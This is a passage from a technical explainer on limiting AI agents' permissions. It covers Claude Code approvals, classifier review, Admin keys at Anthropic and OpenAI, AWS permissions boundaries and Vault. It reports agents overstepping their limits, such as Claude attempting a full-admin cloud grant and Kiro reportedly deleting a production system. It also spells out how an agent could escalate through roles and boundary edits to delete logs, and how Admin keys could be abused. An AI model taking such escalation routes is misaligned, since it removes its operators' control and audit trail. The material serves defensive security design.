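| `find` | 29.0% | Search for files and run other programs on them |
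| `rm` | 22.2% | Delete files permanently |
| `curl` | 21.3% | Download from or upload to any website |
| `git push` | 19.7% | Send code changes to a remote repository |
| `python` | 14.5% | Run any Python script |

A developer who lets the agent run any Python script has in practice also let it delete files, upload data and possibly edit its own settings, whatever the other rules permit. Only 1.1% of the permission files, about 200, contained any deny rule.

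The sample is large but unusual. Developers normally keep these local files out of shared repositories, so UpGuard saw only published ones, perhaps from inexperienced developers or personal experiments. Careful companies with private repositories and managed settings would not appear in the sample. UpGuard sometimes calls the files users, though one developer can publish several. It also measured only the permissions in the files, and not whether they led to any damage.

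Anthropic's usage figures suggest that people who don't publish their settings also grant broad permissions. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had created a rule allowing some shell commands. It also found that 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, where the protected-path check does not apply.

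Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they review a few large decisions more closely than many small ones.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behavior the study measured. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt's text with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer at work, so the study may overstate how often developers approve dangerous commands. The drop in refusals during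 a session is harder to explain by low stakes, since the stakes stayed the same throughout. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to support making auto mode the default.

In default mode, a request to change a settings file appears as another of these prompts, and a tired developer might approve it along with the rest. Prompts also take time, even when the developer reads every one. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that asking about every file write and shell command prevents a user from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sandbox as high maintenance because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

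Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that reviews the agent's actions. In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to grant a cloud role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the mismatch. This check is useful, but a second key would have made the grant impossible without the operator.

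A classifier can also misjudge its input. Li and colleagues found that the reviewing models in both Claude Code and Codex CLI receive text that the agent controls, and that Codex CLI saves the reviewer's verdict in a file the agent can write. Both products blocked the action when the reviewer crashed or sent a malformed reply. The researchers did not try to trick a reviewer into approving something harmful. Anthropic commissioned Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, to try this, and the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

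The two accounts differ on how many tokens (the units of text that models process) review uses. Anthropic says it adds a small number per action, and it stopped charging most subscribers for them. Li and colleagues measured 30,000 to 180,000 input tokens per reviewed action in Claude Code, against about 6,000 in Codex CLI. They used an OpenAI model as the reviewer in both, so Claude Code's normal figures may differ. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

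## Admin keys and ordinary keys at AI model providers

On a developer's computer, an agent's permissions are stored in files that the agent may be able to edit. A company that sells access to an AI model over the internet stores permissions on its own servers, so it can separate routine work from administration by issuing two types of key. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this. Customers use an ordinary key to send prompts to a model and receive its answers. They use an Admin key to manage their organization, which is the shared account that holds their members, keys and bills.

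Both companies divide an organization into smaller units, which Anthropic calls workspaces and OpenAI calls projects. Both also offer service accounts, which are identities for programs rather than people. The table covers Anthropic's Console, where developers manage their API access, and OpenAI's equivalent, the API Platform. The Anthropic column draws on the company's *Admin API*, *Create an Admin API key* and *Authentication*. The OpenAI column draws on OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* and *Projects*. Its information on usage records comes from cljdoc's *Admin*, which documents a third-party client.

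| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates an ordinary key? | A member whose role allows it, in the web console | An Admin key can create one for a service account; users have their own keys too |
| Who creates an Admin key? | A member with the admin role, in the web console | An organization owner, or an existing Admin key |
| What does an ordinary key open? | Models, and sometimes administration | Models and stored data, within the key's permissions |
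| What does an Admin key open? | Administrative APIs | Administrative APIs only |
| Members and invitations | Admin key | Admin key |
| Workspaces or projects | Admin key | Admin key |
| Spending limits | Admin key for workspace rate limits; per-user spending limits need an Enterprise key with that scope | Admin key |
| Usage and cost records | Admin key | Admin key |
| Audit log | Admin key, read only | Admin key, read only |

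Mistral's *Admin API overview* describes the same division of keys, but only customers on Enterprise plans can have an Admin key.

### Can an Admin key do routine work?

According to OpenAI, its Admin keys work only on administration endpoints (an endpoint is an address on the server that handles one kind of request). Admin keys and ordinary keys have no permissions in common.

Anthropic's dedicated Admin key looks similar, since Anthropic lists only administrative APIs for it. But Anthropic also accepts personal keys for administration, unless their creator restricted them to one workspace. A personal key has the same permissions as its owner, so an agent holding an administrator's unrestricted key can both call a model and remove someone from the organization without escalating its privileges. According to an older version of Anthropic's documentation, administration required a special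 Admin key, so personal keys gained this ability later.

Disjoint permissions matter most before any theft, because a developer has no reason to paste an Admin key into an agent's configuration if the key cannot call a model. At Railway, some users fixed an error by switching to a broader token. Anthropic's overlapping permissions allow the same mistake but make it less convenient. A program with an unrestricted key has to name a workspace in every request or Anthropic returns an error, while a program with a single-workspace key doesn't have to name one. An operator can also find the risky keys by listing keys through the Admin API, which reports whether each key covers one workspace or the whole organization and whose identity it uses.

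### Can an Admin key create ordinary keys?

An OpenAI Admin key does not itself give access to models, but it can be used to create a service account, and the server's reply includes a working key for that account. A thief with a fully privileged Admin key could therefore get model access with one request. The thief could first use the Admin key to delete the project's spending limit. OpenAI's *Admin API Keys* documents a request that creates further Admin keys, so the thief could also make a spare that keeps working after the operator deletes the stolen one. To recover, the operator has to delete the stolen key and look for new Admin keys, service accounts and members.

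The owner can prevent most of this by choosing narrower permissions when creating the key. For example, a security tool that only reads the audit log can have a key that allows nothing else. But in the forum thread *Admin API Key doesn't work unless explicit permissions are given*, users found that raising a limited Admin key to full permissions had no effect, and one of them worked around this by creating a new key. An owner who has run into that bug may grant full permissions from the start. OpenAI also has separate Admin keys for ChatGPT workspaces, and its *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console* warns that a key created by an owner can default to all permissions and no expiry date.

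Anthropic requires a person to create ordinary keys in the web console. Its Admin API can only list them, rename them and change their status. A thief with an Admin key therefore cannot get model access with a single request, but the documented operations suggest two slower ways:

- The thief can invite an email address they control as a developer. Developers may manage keys, so the thief can then sign in to the console and create one there. The operator would see an unfamiliar member in the list.
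- If the thief also has an ordinary key that the operator disabled after an earlier leak, they could probably switch it back on, because disabling is reversible. Deleting a leaked key is safer.

An administrator can also sign in and get a short-lived token with the `org:admin` scope, which is more powerful than the Admin key. The token allows its holder to create service accounts and change the rules that let outside programs use them, so anyone who steals it could give a program access to models without visiting the console.

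Anthropic's restriction on creating keys has to make up for the lack of Admin keys with narrower permissions. Every Console Admin key works on every endpoint that accepts Admin keys, so a tool that only needs cost reports can also remove members and disable the keys that agents depend on. An Admin key can't remove anyone with the admin role, so a thief can't lock out the operator that way.

OpenAI's audit log is better protected than the rest of the system. An owner has to switch it on, but after that only OpenAI's support staff can switch it off, and OpenAI says the Admin API cannot delete the log's entries. In effect, OpenAI holds another key to the log that neither the agent nor the operator has. OpenAI does not promise to keep the entries forever, so it recommends exporting copies.

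### A leaked key, step by step

Suppose the support agent from the ticket example calls an OpenAI model with a service account's key. The agent's project has a hard spending limit of $1,000 a month and has spent $300 when an engineer accidentally publishes the key.

The thief can spend the remaining $700 on their own prompts, and another $1,000 next month if nobody notices. The limit covers the whole project, so if the thief reaches it, the support agent stops working too. The thief can also read or delete any stored files that the key's permissions cover. The example key in OpenAI's *Manage service accounts with Terraform* can only create model responses, so a thief with a key like that should be unable to delete files. No ordinary key lets the thief raise the limit, invite members or issue another key.

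With the Admin key, the operator can:

1. Cut off access. Deleting the key is the obvious step, but the documentation of OpenAI's Ruby library says this returns an error if the key belongs to a service account. The operator deletes the service account instead.
2. Create a replacement service account with the same narrow role, request a key for it and give that key to the agent. For planned replacements, OpenAI recommends doing this before deleting the old account, which avoids an interruption. After a leak, that order gives the thief more time.
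3. Check the usage records to see how much the thief spent, and search the audit log for unexpected changes to keys, members or settings. The audit log does not contain prompts or answers, so it won't show what the thief asked the model.

At Anthropic, a script with the Admin key could disable the leaked key overnight but could not create a new one, so the support agent would stay offline until somebody signed in to the console and created one. Anthropic also lets an organization restrict the internet addresses from which its keys work, which might have made the leaked key useless to the thief.

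Neither Admin key can recover data the thief has copied or reverse spending from before the operator cut off access. To restore files the thief deleted, the company would need its own copies. A hard limit caps the bill, though it does not stop the theft, so there is good reason to keep the limit close to what the agent normally spends.

### Short-lived tokens instead of static keys

An ordinary key can remain valid for years, so a leak may do harm long after it happens. Anthropic made a replacement, Workload Identity Federation, generally available on 17 June 2026. The announcement, Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026), also introduced its service accounts. OpenAI offers a similar system. In both, a program proves who it is with a signed token from a platform it already runs on, such as AWS or GitHub Actions:

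1. An administrator tells the model provider to trust that platform and writes a rule. The rule might allow jobs from the main branch of one code repository to act as a particular service account.
2. The program gets a signed token from its platform and sends it to the model provider.
3. The provider checks the signature, compares the token's contents with the rule and returns a short-lived access token for the service account.

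In OpenAI's example, the access token lasts an hour, and the program must prove its identity again to get a new one. A thief who copied only the token therefore loses access when it expires, but one who controls the program's machine can keep getting new tokens.

OpenAI does not allow these rules to include Admin API permissions, so an agent cannot become an administrator through one. Anthropic allows its rules to grant administrative access so that automated programs can manage an organization without a static key. A token with `org:admin` covers the whole organization even if its rule belongs to one workspace, so an operator using Anthropic has to check that the agent's own rule lacks that scope.

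The change may only move the static secret elsewhere. WSO2's *Authenticate Agents with their own Agent ID to Claude API* connects an agent to Claude without an Anthropic key, but the agent signs in to WSO2's identity server with an ID and a secret. Anyone who steals that secret may be able to connect the same way. Anthropic similarly warns about long-lived credentials earlier in the chain.

### Hivenet Router: an admin key that needs a restart

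Hivenet Router is software that a company runs itself to distribute requests among the machines that host its models. Its terminology is confusing here, because Hivenet uses "agent" for the program on each of those machines. An AI agent that sends prompts is a "client". Hivenet gives each role its own credential:

| Credential | What a thief gains | How the operator replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret shared by the model machines | Can connect an unauthorized machine | Restart the router and every model machine |
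| Client key | Can send requests within the key's permissions and quotas | Edit a file and tell the router to reload it, or use the admin endpoints |
| Admin key | Can control the router, and in one mode the client keys | Restart the router, usually twice |

The router will not start if its admin endpoints are open to anyone, unless the operator sets an override meant for isolated testing. Its client endpoints are open unless the operator configures authentication. Somebody who installs the router without reading the instructions might therefore let strangers use the models, but not administer the system.

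An admin key for Hivenet's router doesn't automatically work as a client key, so the two normally share no permissions, as at OpenAI. Whether an admin key can create client keys depends on how the operator sets up the router. In static mode, client keys are in a file, and the admin endpoints for managing keys are inactive. In dynamic mode, an admin key can add client keys while the router is running. The request to add a client key contains only its hash, a fingerprint computed from the key, so someone who stole the admin key could make up a client key, compute its hash and register it. For this reason, Hivenet requires an admin key in dynamic mode.

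Replacing an admin key takes more work because a running router does not pick up changes to the environment variable that holds the key. In the planned procedure Hivenet describes, the operator adds the new key beside the old one, restarts the router, moves every tool to the new key, removes the old key and restarts again. Each restart can lose requests that are waiting or in progress. In dynamic mode, a restart also erases the list of client keys, and every client gets an error until another program reloads the list. Policies that the operator changed through the admin endpoints revert to the saved version.

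An operator who replaces the admin key every month would restart the router 24 times a year. Draining traffic first reduces lost requests, but somebody has to schedule the work, and the models are unavailable in the meantime. After a theft, the operator can skip the overlap and restart once, but this breaks any tool that still uses the old key. Static client keys need no restart, so the most powerful key in daily use is harder to replace than the weakest, and a busy operator has a reason to put off replacing it. Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can create a second Admin key, switch their tools over and delete the first without restarting the provider's service.

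## AWS permissions boundaries: an agent that may create roles

Model providers can withhold administrative access from an ordinary key because sending a prompt never requires a change of permissions. Deploying software often requires such a change. On the cloud platform Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program usually gets its access from a role, an identity with permissions attached that a program or person can use temporarily. A new program often needs a new role, so an agent that deploys software must routinely create roles, even though creating one is an administrative operation.

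An AWS permissions boundary lets the agent create roles but limits what those roles can do. The operator could instead keep role creation behind the admin key and handle every request personally, but this can be slow. The blog Barking Iguana describes a setup where each new role needs a ticket to a central team, and the queue is a week long. An agent that finishes a feature in an hour would wait a week to release it.

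### How an agent makes a role stronger than itself

Suppose the company with the support system has a second agent that deploys its software. This deployment agent can create roles and attach policies to them (a policy is a document that lists what an identity may do), but it can't delete logs. AWS supplies a ready-made policy called AdministratorAccess, which permits everything. Without a cap, the agent can escalate in three steps:

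1. Create a role and list itself among the identities allowed to use it.
2. Attach AdministratorAccess to the role.
3. Switch to the role and delete the logs.

The agent needs no stolen credential or software flaw for this, because AWS permits each step.

The agent can also use a role indirectly, through a program it writes. The `iam:PassRole` permission lets an identity assign a role to an AWS service, such as a server or a Lambda function (a small program that AWS runs on demand). A deployment agent needs this permission to give its programs their roles, but it could also give a program an administrator role and have the code delete the logs. If a powerful role already exists in the account, the agent can pass that one without creating anything. The operator therefore has to limit both what new roles can do and which existing roles the agent may pass or change, for example by name.

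### The boundary as an intersection

In AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM), the service that checks permissions, a permissions boundary is a policy that sets the maximum permissions of a user or role but grants none itself. According to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, an action generally needs permission from both the identity's own policy and its boundary. An explicit deny in either policy overrides any permission.

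Let I be the actions that the identity's policies allow, B the actions that its boundary allows, and D the actions that any policy explicitly denies. The effective permissions are

E = (I ∩ B) − D.

AWS's example is a user called Shirley, whose boundary allows access to three services, for storage, monitoring and servers. Her only other policy allows her to create users. The boundary and the policy have no permissions in common, so Shirley can't do anything.

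The exceptions come from resource-based policies, which an operator attaches to a resource, such as a storage bucket, to specify who may use it. Let R be what such a policy grants. Within one account, the result depends on whom the policy names:

| Identity named in the resource's policy | Effective permissions |
|---|---|
| A user | ((I ∩ B) ∪ R) − D |
| A role | ((I ∪ R) ∩ B) − D |
| One session of a role | ((I ∩ B) ∪ R) − D |

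A session is one temporary use of a role. If the resource's policy grants a permission to a role, the boundary still limits it. If the policy grants the permission to a user or a session, it applies even when the boundary doesn't list the action, unless there is an explicit deny.

AWS illustrates the difference with a user called Nikhil. His boundary explicitly denies access to the bucket that holds the logs, so he can't use it even if somebody adds him to the bucket's policy. The boundary has no rule about stored secrets, so he can read any secret whose own policy names him. An operator should therefore explicitly deny the actions that matter most, such as reading an admin key, instead of just leaving them out of the boundary.

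### A deployment agent with a boundary

The operator writes a boundary called AppBoundary for every role that the deployment agent creates. It allows reading orders (O) and writing performance measurements (M), and explicitly denies changing permissions (C) and deleting logs (L). Then the operator gives the agent a policy with four conditions:

- The agent may create a role only if the request attaches AppBoundary.
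- It may attach or edit policies only on roles that already have AppBoundary.
- It may not remove AppBoundary from a role or put another boundary in its place.
- It may not edit AppBoundary itself.

If the agent creates a role and attaches AdministratorAccess, the role's own policy allows {O, M, C, L} and everything else on AWS. The boundary allows only {O, M}, so the role can read orders and write measurements. It can't create a stronger role, because C is outside the boundary.

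If the agent's own role can't read orders, the agent still in effect gains that access by creating a role that can. AWS describes the same effect in an example where an administrator, María, lets a colleague, Zhang, create users. Zhang has no access to the storage service, but he can create a user who has it, so María in effect trusts him with it. When the operator tests which permissions the agent can reach, everything inside the boundary counts as the agent's, so the boundary must not contain any administrative operation.

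AWS's *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries* includes a sample policy that requires a boundary at creation and forbids removing or editing it. The sample allows no other IAM actions, and readers are meant to add the ones their developers need. If a reader adds permission to attach policies without limiting it to roles that have the boundary, the agent can attach AdministratorAccess to its own role. María's policies address this case for users by allowing policy changes only on users that have the boundary.

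### Leaving out the ban on editing

Suppose the operator forgets to stop the agent from editing AppBoundary. The agent has general permission to update policies because it maintains the ones its programs use. AWS stores several versions of a policy and enforces the one marked as the default.

1. The agent creates a role with AppBoundary and AdministratorAccess attached. AWS accepts the request, and the role can do only {O, M}.
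2. The agent writes a new version of AppBoundary that allows every action, and makes it the default.
3. The role's own policy already allowed everything, and now its boundary does too. Without any change to the role itself, its permissions grow from {O, M} to everything on AWS, including C and L.
4. The agent switches to the role and deletes the logs.

Every other role that relies on AppBoundary loses its cap at the same moment. Omitting one of the other conditions gives a shorter route:

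| Missing condition | Escalation |
|---|---|
| Boundary required at creation | Create a role without a boundary and attach AdministratorAccess |
| Policy changes only on bounded roles | Attach AdministratorAccess to the agent's own role |
| No removing or replacing the boundary | Create a bounded role, then take the boundary off |

AWS's example policy lets Zhang reset passwords and create access keys for every user except María, so that he can help people who can't sign in. But if the account has a second administrator whom the policy doesn't list, Zhang can create a key for that person and use it to act as an administrator. His own boundary doesn't limit the new key, because AWS treats its requests as coming from the other user.

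### Limits set outside the agent's account

A company can group its AWS accounts into an organization, with one management account in charge of the member accounts. At the organization level, the company can set a service control policy (SCP) that limits every user and role in a member account. AWS says an SCP applies even to someone with AdministratorAccess and to the account's root user, the identity that comes with each account and has full access by default. If S is the set of actions the SCPs allow, the usual rule becomes E = (I ∩ B ∩ S) − D.

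An SCP can make up for a mistake in the agent's policy. If the SCP denies everyone but the central team permission to change AppBoundary, AWS will refuse the agent's attempt to create a new version. The agent can't edit the SCP from a member account unless someone has delegated that power to the account.

AWS doesn't apply service control policies (SCPs) to users and roles in the management account, so an agent should never work there. SCPs also don't restrict outsiders whom an account has given access. Resource control policies can cover that gap by limiting access to resources instead of limiting the account's users, but according to AWS's *Org Management account*, they don't affect resources in the management account either.

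Logs belong in a separate account for a related reason. María's boundary denies new users access to the logs bucket, but it can't restrict an older role that has no boundary. It can't restrict the root user either, because boundaries apply only to IAM users and roles. If the logs are in another account that gives the agent's account no permission to delete them, an agent that takes over its whole account still can't erase them. The same layout, which PocketOS lacked, also protects backups.

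Nobody can move the root user out of its account, but the operator can keep the root user's password and other credentials off every machine the agent can read. The management account's root user needs the most protection because no service control policy (SCP) limits it.

### The Kiro outage of December 2025

In December 2025, Amazon had an outage while its engineers were using Kiro, the company's coding agent. The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about its cause and importance. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper spoke to four unnamed people and reported a 13-hour interruption after engineers let the agent fix a problem without intervening. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, Kiro had decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system. One of the newspaper's sources called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

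Amazon called the interruption brief and blamed misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon also argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It didn't address in its post whether Kiro deleted the system.

The Financial Times reported that AI tools had been involved in at least two outages. Amazon told the newspaper that the second did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both of Amazon's statements could be true if the incident involved an internal system outside AWS, but Amazon hasn't published enough detail to check this.

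The accounts differ less on permissions. The Financial Times, in a passage reposted in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, reported that Amazon gave AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers in both cases didn't need the usual approval from a second person. Amazon said Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the engineer in the December incident had "broader permissions than expected".

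Misconfigured access and a bad decision by the agent could both have contributed. Access controls can stop an agent from deleting a system, but they don't stop it from trying. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, though its post gives no figures. If the Financial Times is right about the deletion, giving Kiro a role that couldn't delete production systems would have prevented it, whoever was to blame. Amazon hasn't released the policy for the role involved, so it isn't clear which limit was missing.

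Amazon later introduced mandatory peer review for production access, among other safeguards. This is two-person control, so an engineer has to wait for a colleague. Amazon doesn't specify whether the colleague reviews each change or only the initial access. If the colleague reviews only the access, an agent could still make many unreviewed changes after getting it.

### AWS's agent-identity features of 2026

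Giving an agent the engineer's permissions also makes the audit log harder to interpret, because the log may not show which of them acted. AWS's guidance for agents instead recommends separate limits for the agent, with broad limits in its role and permissions boundary and a session policy to limit single operations. A session policy can only narrow what the role allows, so an operator could use one to restrict the deployment agent to one program for each job.

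A role created during a short session can last for years. According to AWS's *Understanding permissions*, the AWS feature for temporary delegated access uses permissions boundaries to limit any roles created during that access.

In October 2026, AWS and Keyfactor, a company that manages digital certificates, published a reference architecture for agents that use tools through MCP. It is a design for customers to build, not a new IAM feature. According to WorkOS's *Your AI agent shouldn't inherit your admin's permissions* (2026), the agent gets its own token and a delegation signed by the user, but never the user's credentials. The tool server checks that the user, the delegation and the agent match before running anything.

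AWS followed with previews of several features:

- **IAM Credential Broker**, announced on 29 November, stores credentials for outside services such as Salesforce and Microsoft Azure. ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場* reports that programs using OAuth receive only short-lived tokens, and that an agent acting for a user gets only that user's access. The broker can also hand out API keys, which may last much longer. After the user approves access once, the broker renews the tokens without asking again.
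- **Verifiable workload identities** distinguish between agents that share a role. AWS bases each identity on information from the service that runs the agent, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*. Operators can use these identities in access policies and in CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests. The preview covers agents on two AWS services, so it doesn't help with one on an engineer's laptop.

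Steele (2026) built a demonstration for laptops in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, using another new AWS feature, which copies details from a company's sign-in system into CloudTrail. Coding agents set environment variables that identify them, such as `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`, and Steele uses these to mark a request as the agent's. Steele assumes that agents generally don't hide, but a manipulated agent might remove the variable and pass for the engineer. The label is therefore better evidence about an agent's honest mistakes than about an attack.

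None of these features caps the roles that an agent creates. An operator who lets an agent create roles still needs a boundary.

### What boundaries cost to maintain

A boundary can be at most 6,144 characters long, and each role can have only one. AWS therefore recommends attaching boundaries to the roles that developers create instead of to the developers, who need a wider range of permissions. It suggests writing a few boundaries for common kinds of program and letting developers choose among them. An agent with that choice can create a role under each boundary and use them all, so the operator must assume the agent can obtain every permission those boundaries allow.

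Boundaries also block legitimate work. In AWS's example, Zhang forgets to attach the required boundary when he creates Nikhil's user. AWS refuses the request, and Zhang has to select the boundary and try again. That takes a minute, but a permission missing from the boundary itself can be harder to spot. If the deployment agent's new program needs a service that AppBoundary leaves out, AWS will still create the role. The program then fails when it tries to use the service, and the agent can't fix this without the operator.

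Adding a boundary can break access that used to work. Some resource policies use the `NotPrincipal` element to deny everyone except a list of named identities. AWS warns that such a policy always denies a user or role that has a boundary, even one on the list, and recommends rewriting the policy with a different condition. A mistake in an SCP can affect many accounts at once, so AWS tells customers to test each SCP thoroughly before applying it to the whole organization.

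Evidence shows that operators and vendors get permissions wrong, but not how often. AWS's maturity levels for agent identity include an early stage at which least-privilege policies exist "although drift is common", but AWS gives no number. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, found that AWS's own starter toolkit for deploying agents created roles with broad privileges across the whole account. A company that required a boundary on every new role would have capped those privileges. However, if the toolkit didn't attach the boundary, AWS would have refused to create the role and the deployment would have failed.

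## HashiCorp Vault: root token, shared recovery keys and audit log

An AWS boundary limits what an agent's roles can do, but the operator still has to store the strongest credential somewhere and replace it if it is lost. HashiCorp Vault is a server that stores secrets, such as passwords and API keys, and gives them to programs that prove their identity. A company might use it to store a secret like the Railway token that the PocketOS agent found in a file. Vault's strongest credential is the root token, which permits everything. HashiCorp advises operators to revoke it after setup and to create another only in an emergency. Creating a new one requires several people.

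### From the first root token to the next

An operator sets up a new server with the command `vault operator init`, which prints a root token that never expires and a set of key shares. The server starts sealed, meaning it can find its data but can't decrypt it. HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal* describes three layers of keys. An encryption key protects the data, a root key (which is not the root token) protects the encryption key, and an unseal key protects the root key. By default, Vault splits the unseal key into shares for different people to hold.

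Whoever runs this command sees every share, unless the operator supplies each holder's public encryption key so that only that holder can read their share. The command also outputs the root token, so an agent that installs software shouldn't run it.

To unseal the server, the holders enter their shares one at a time until there are enough, and they can do so from different computers. The server then stays unsealed until it restarts, its storage fails badly or somebody seals it again. One person with root privileges can seal it, so a single administrator can lock everything immediately during a break-in, but unsealing it again takes a quorum of share holders.

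The operator uses the root token to set up policies and a way for administrators to sign in, then revokes the token. HashiCorp's *Tokens* suggests that several people watch the screen while a root token is live, to confirm what its holder did and that the token has been revoked. Vault doesn't log requests until somebody turns logging on. HashiCorp's *Best practices for audit logging* recommends doing this immediately after initialization, since the log would otherwise miss the setup and the revocation.

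If an emergency later calls for a root token, the share holders can create one, as HashiCorp's *Regenerate a Vault root token* explains:

1. An operator starts the process and receives a one-time password and a nonce, a value that identifies this attempt.
2. The operator sends the nonce to the holders, who enter their shares with it.
3. Once enough holders have done so, Vault returns the new root token in encoded form, and the operator decodes it with the one-time password.

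Until April 2026, anyone who could reach the server over the network could start or cancel such an attempt without signing in. Only one attempt can run at a time, so an outsider with no shares could keep the operators from ever finishing one and could block the replacement of shares in the same way. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-08* (2026) reports this flaw as CVE-2026-5807.

Since version 2.0.0, generating a root token has required a valid Vault token as well as the key shares. This keeps outsiders away, but if the company's sign-in system fails and every administrator's token has expired, even a full quorum may be unable to create a root token. HashiCorp's *Important changes* documents a server setting that restores the old behavior, but using it requires permission to edit the server's configuration. An operator should check in a rehearsal that someone would still be able to do this.

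### The agent's token

In everyday use, the agent's token is the agent key and an administrator's token is the admin key. Every action in Vault has a path, and a token's policies specify what its holder may do on each path. The support agent's policy might allow it only to read the password for the orders database. Some administrative paths also require a capability called `sudo`, which the agent should never have.

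Tokens other than root tokens have a limited lifetime, but Vault's default maximum is 32 days, which gives a thief plenty of time to use a stolen token. The operator can set a hard limit of, say, one hour. This is especially important for periodic tokens, which a thief could otherwise keep valid indefinitely by renewing them.

A standard token can create further tokens if its policy permits this, so an agent could issue itself a spare credential. Vault records which token created which, and revoking the agent's token also revokes all the tokens that descend from it. An orphan token has no parent and would survive, so the operator has to withhold the permission to create one. Vault also offers batch tokens, which can't be renewed or used to create other tokens. They suit an agent with short jobs, but the operator can't revoke a stolen one directly and has to revoke its parent or wait for it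 to expire.

### How Shamir's scheme splits a key

Vault uses Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret so that a stolen share doesn't make the rest easier to guess and one lost share doesn't make the secret unrecoverable. Simply cutting a password into five pieces would cause both problems. The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola but two do not.

Suppose the secret is 12 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The software picks two random numbers, here 4 and 2, and uses them to write

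f(x) = 12 + 4x + 2x².

The secret is f(0), and each holder gets the value of f at a different point:

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 1 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

For any formula of this kind, f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). Holders 1, 2 and 3 can therefore compute 3 − 33 + 8 = −22, which is 12 modulo 17. Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers.

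Suppose a thief has only the shares of holders 1 and 2. If the secret is s, then by the same equation holder 3's share must be s + 13. A secret of 12 would make that share 8, and a secret of 0 would make it 13. Every possible secret fits exactly one value of the missing share. Because the software chose its numbers at random, all 17 secrets remain equally likely, and the thief learns nothing about the secret from the two shares. The same is true of a real key, which is far longer.

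The split protects a sealed server and its backups. Once the holders have unsealed the server, the whole root key is in its memory, and someone who takes over the machine may be able to copy it.

### The odds for three holders out of five

If each of the five holders is available with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of reaching at least three is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

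For p = 0.9 this is 0.0729 + 0.3281 + 0.5905, or about 0.991. By the same formula, a thief who gets each share with probability 0.05 has a probability of about 0.0012 of getting three or more. A single key with one holder would be available with probability 0.9 and stolen with probability 0.05, so the quorum is more likely to be available and less likely to be stolen.

Other thresholds favor one side over the other:

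| Shares needed, out of five | Enough holders available | Enough shares stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99999 | 0.226 |
| 2 | 0.9995 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.991 | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 0.919 | 0.00003 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.0000003 |

Requiring all five holders makes theft very unlikely, but the company would be unable to open its own server about four times in ten.

These numbers depend heavily on the holders' risks being independent, and often they aren't. The holders usually work for the same company. They may attend the same offsite or keep their shares in the same password manager, where an agent with access could get the shares without fooling three people. If there is a 1% chance that one break-in to the password manager exposes every share, the risk of theft rises from 0.0012 to about 0.011, and almost all of it comes from that break-in. If there is also a 2% chance that one event makes every holder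 unreachable, availability falls from 0.991 to about 0.972.

Shares also go missing over time. If two holders leave the company and nobody replaces their shares, the remaining three must all be available, which happens with probability 0.729. If a third share disappears, the server keeps running because it needs no shares while unsealed. The loss may go unnoticed until the next restart, when nobody can decrypt the data. Issuing a new set of shares, called rekeying, requires a quorum, so it is best done when the first holder leaves.

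### Automatic unsealing and the key outside Vault

Calling three people whenever a server restarts is slow, and in a cluster they have to unseal each server separately. HashiCorp says automatic unsealing gives most users a better experience. The unseal key is held by an outside service, such as a cloud provider's key management system or a hardware security module (a device built to protect keys), and Vault uses that service to decrypt the root key at startup. With this setup, the operator receives recovery keys instead of unseal keys. Vault splits these among holders in the same way, but they serve a different purpose.

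| Question | Shares of the unseal key | Automatic unsealing |
|---|---|---|
| What decrypts the root key? | A quorum of unseal shares | The outside service |
| Who has to act after a restart? | The share holders | Nobody, if the service works |
| Whose shares authorize a new root token? | Holders of unseal keys | Holders of recovery keys |
| What could a thief with a copy of the storage use to read it? | A quorum of unseal shares | Permission to decrypt with the outside key |
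| What makes the data unrecoverable? | Too few shares left to unseal the server | Permanent loss of the outside key |

Despite their name, recovery keys can't decrypt anything. If the outside service is down, a sealed server stays sealed until the service returns. If somebody permanently deletes the key there, the company loses the whole Vault cluster, even if all five holders supply their recovery keys. Backups don't help because they are encrypted too.

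This puts one of Vault's most dangerous administrative operations, deleting the unseal key, outside Vault. If the deployment agent from the AWS example can delete keys in the account that holds the unseal key, it can destroy every stored secret without any Vault permissions. HashiCorp recommends strict control over this key, for example with AWS service control policies. The operator can switch back to ordinary key shares, but only while the external key still works.

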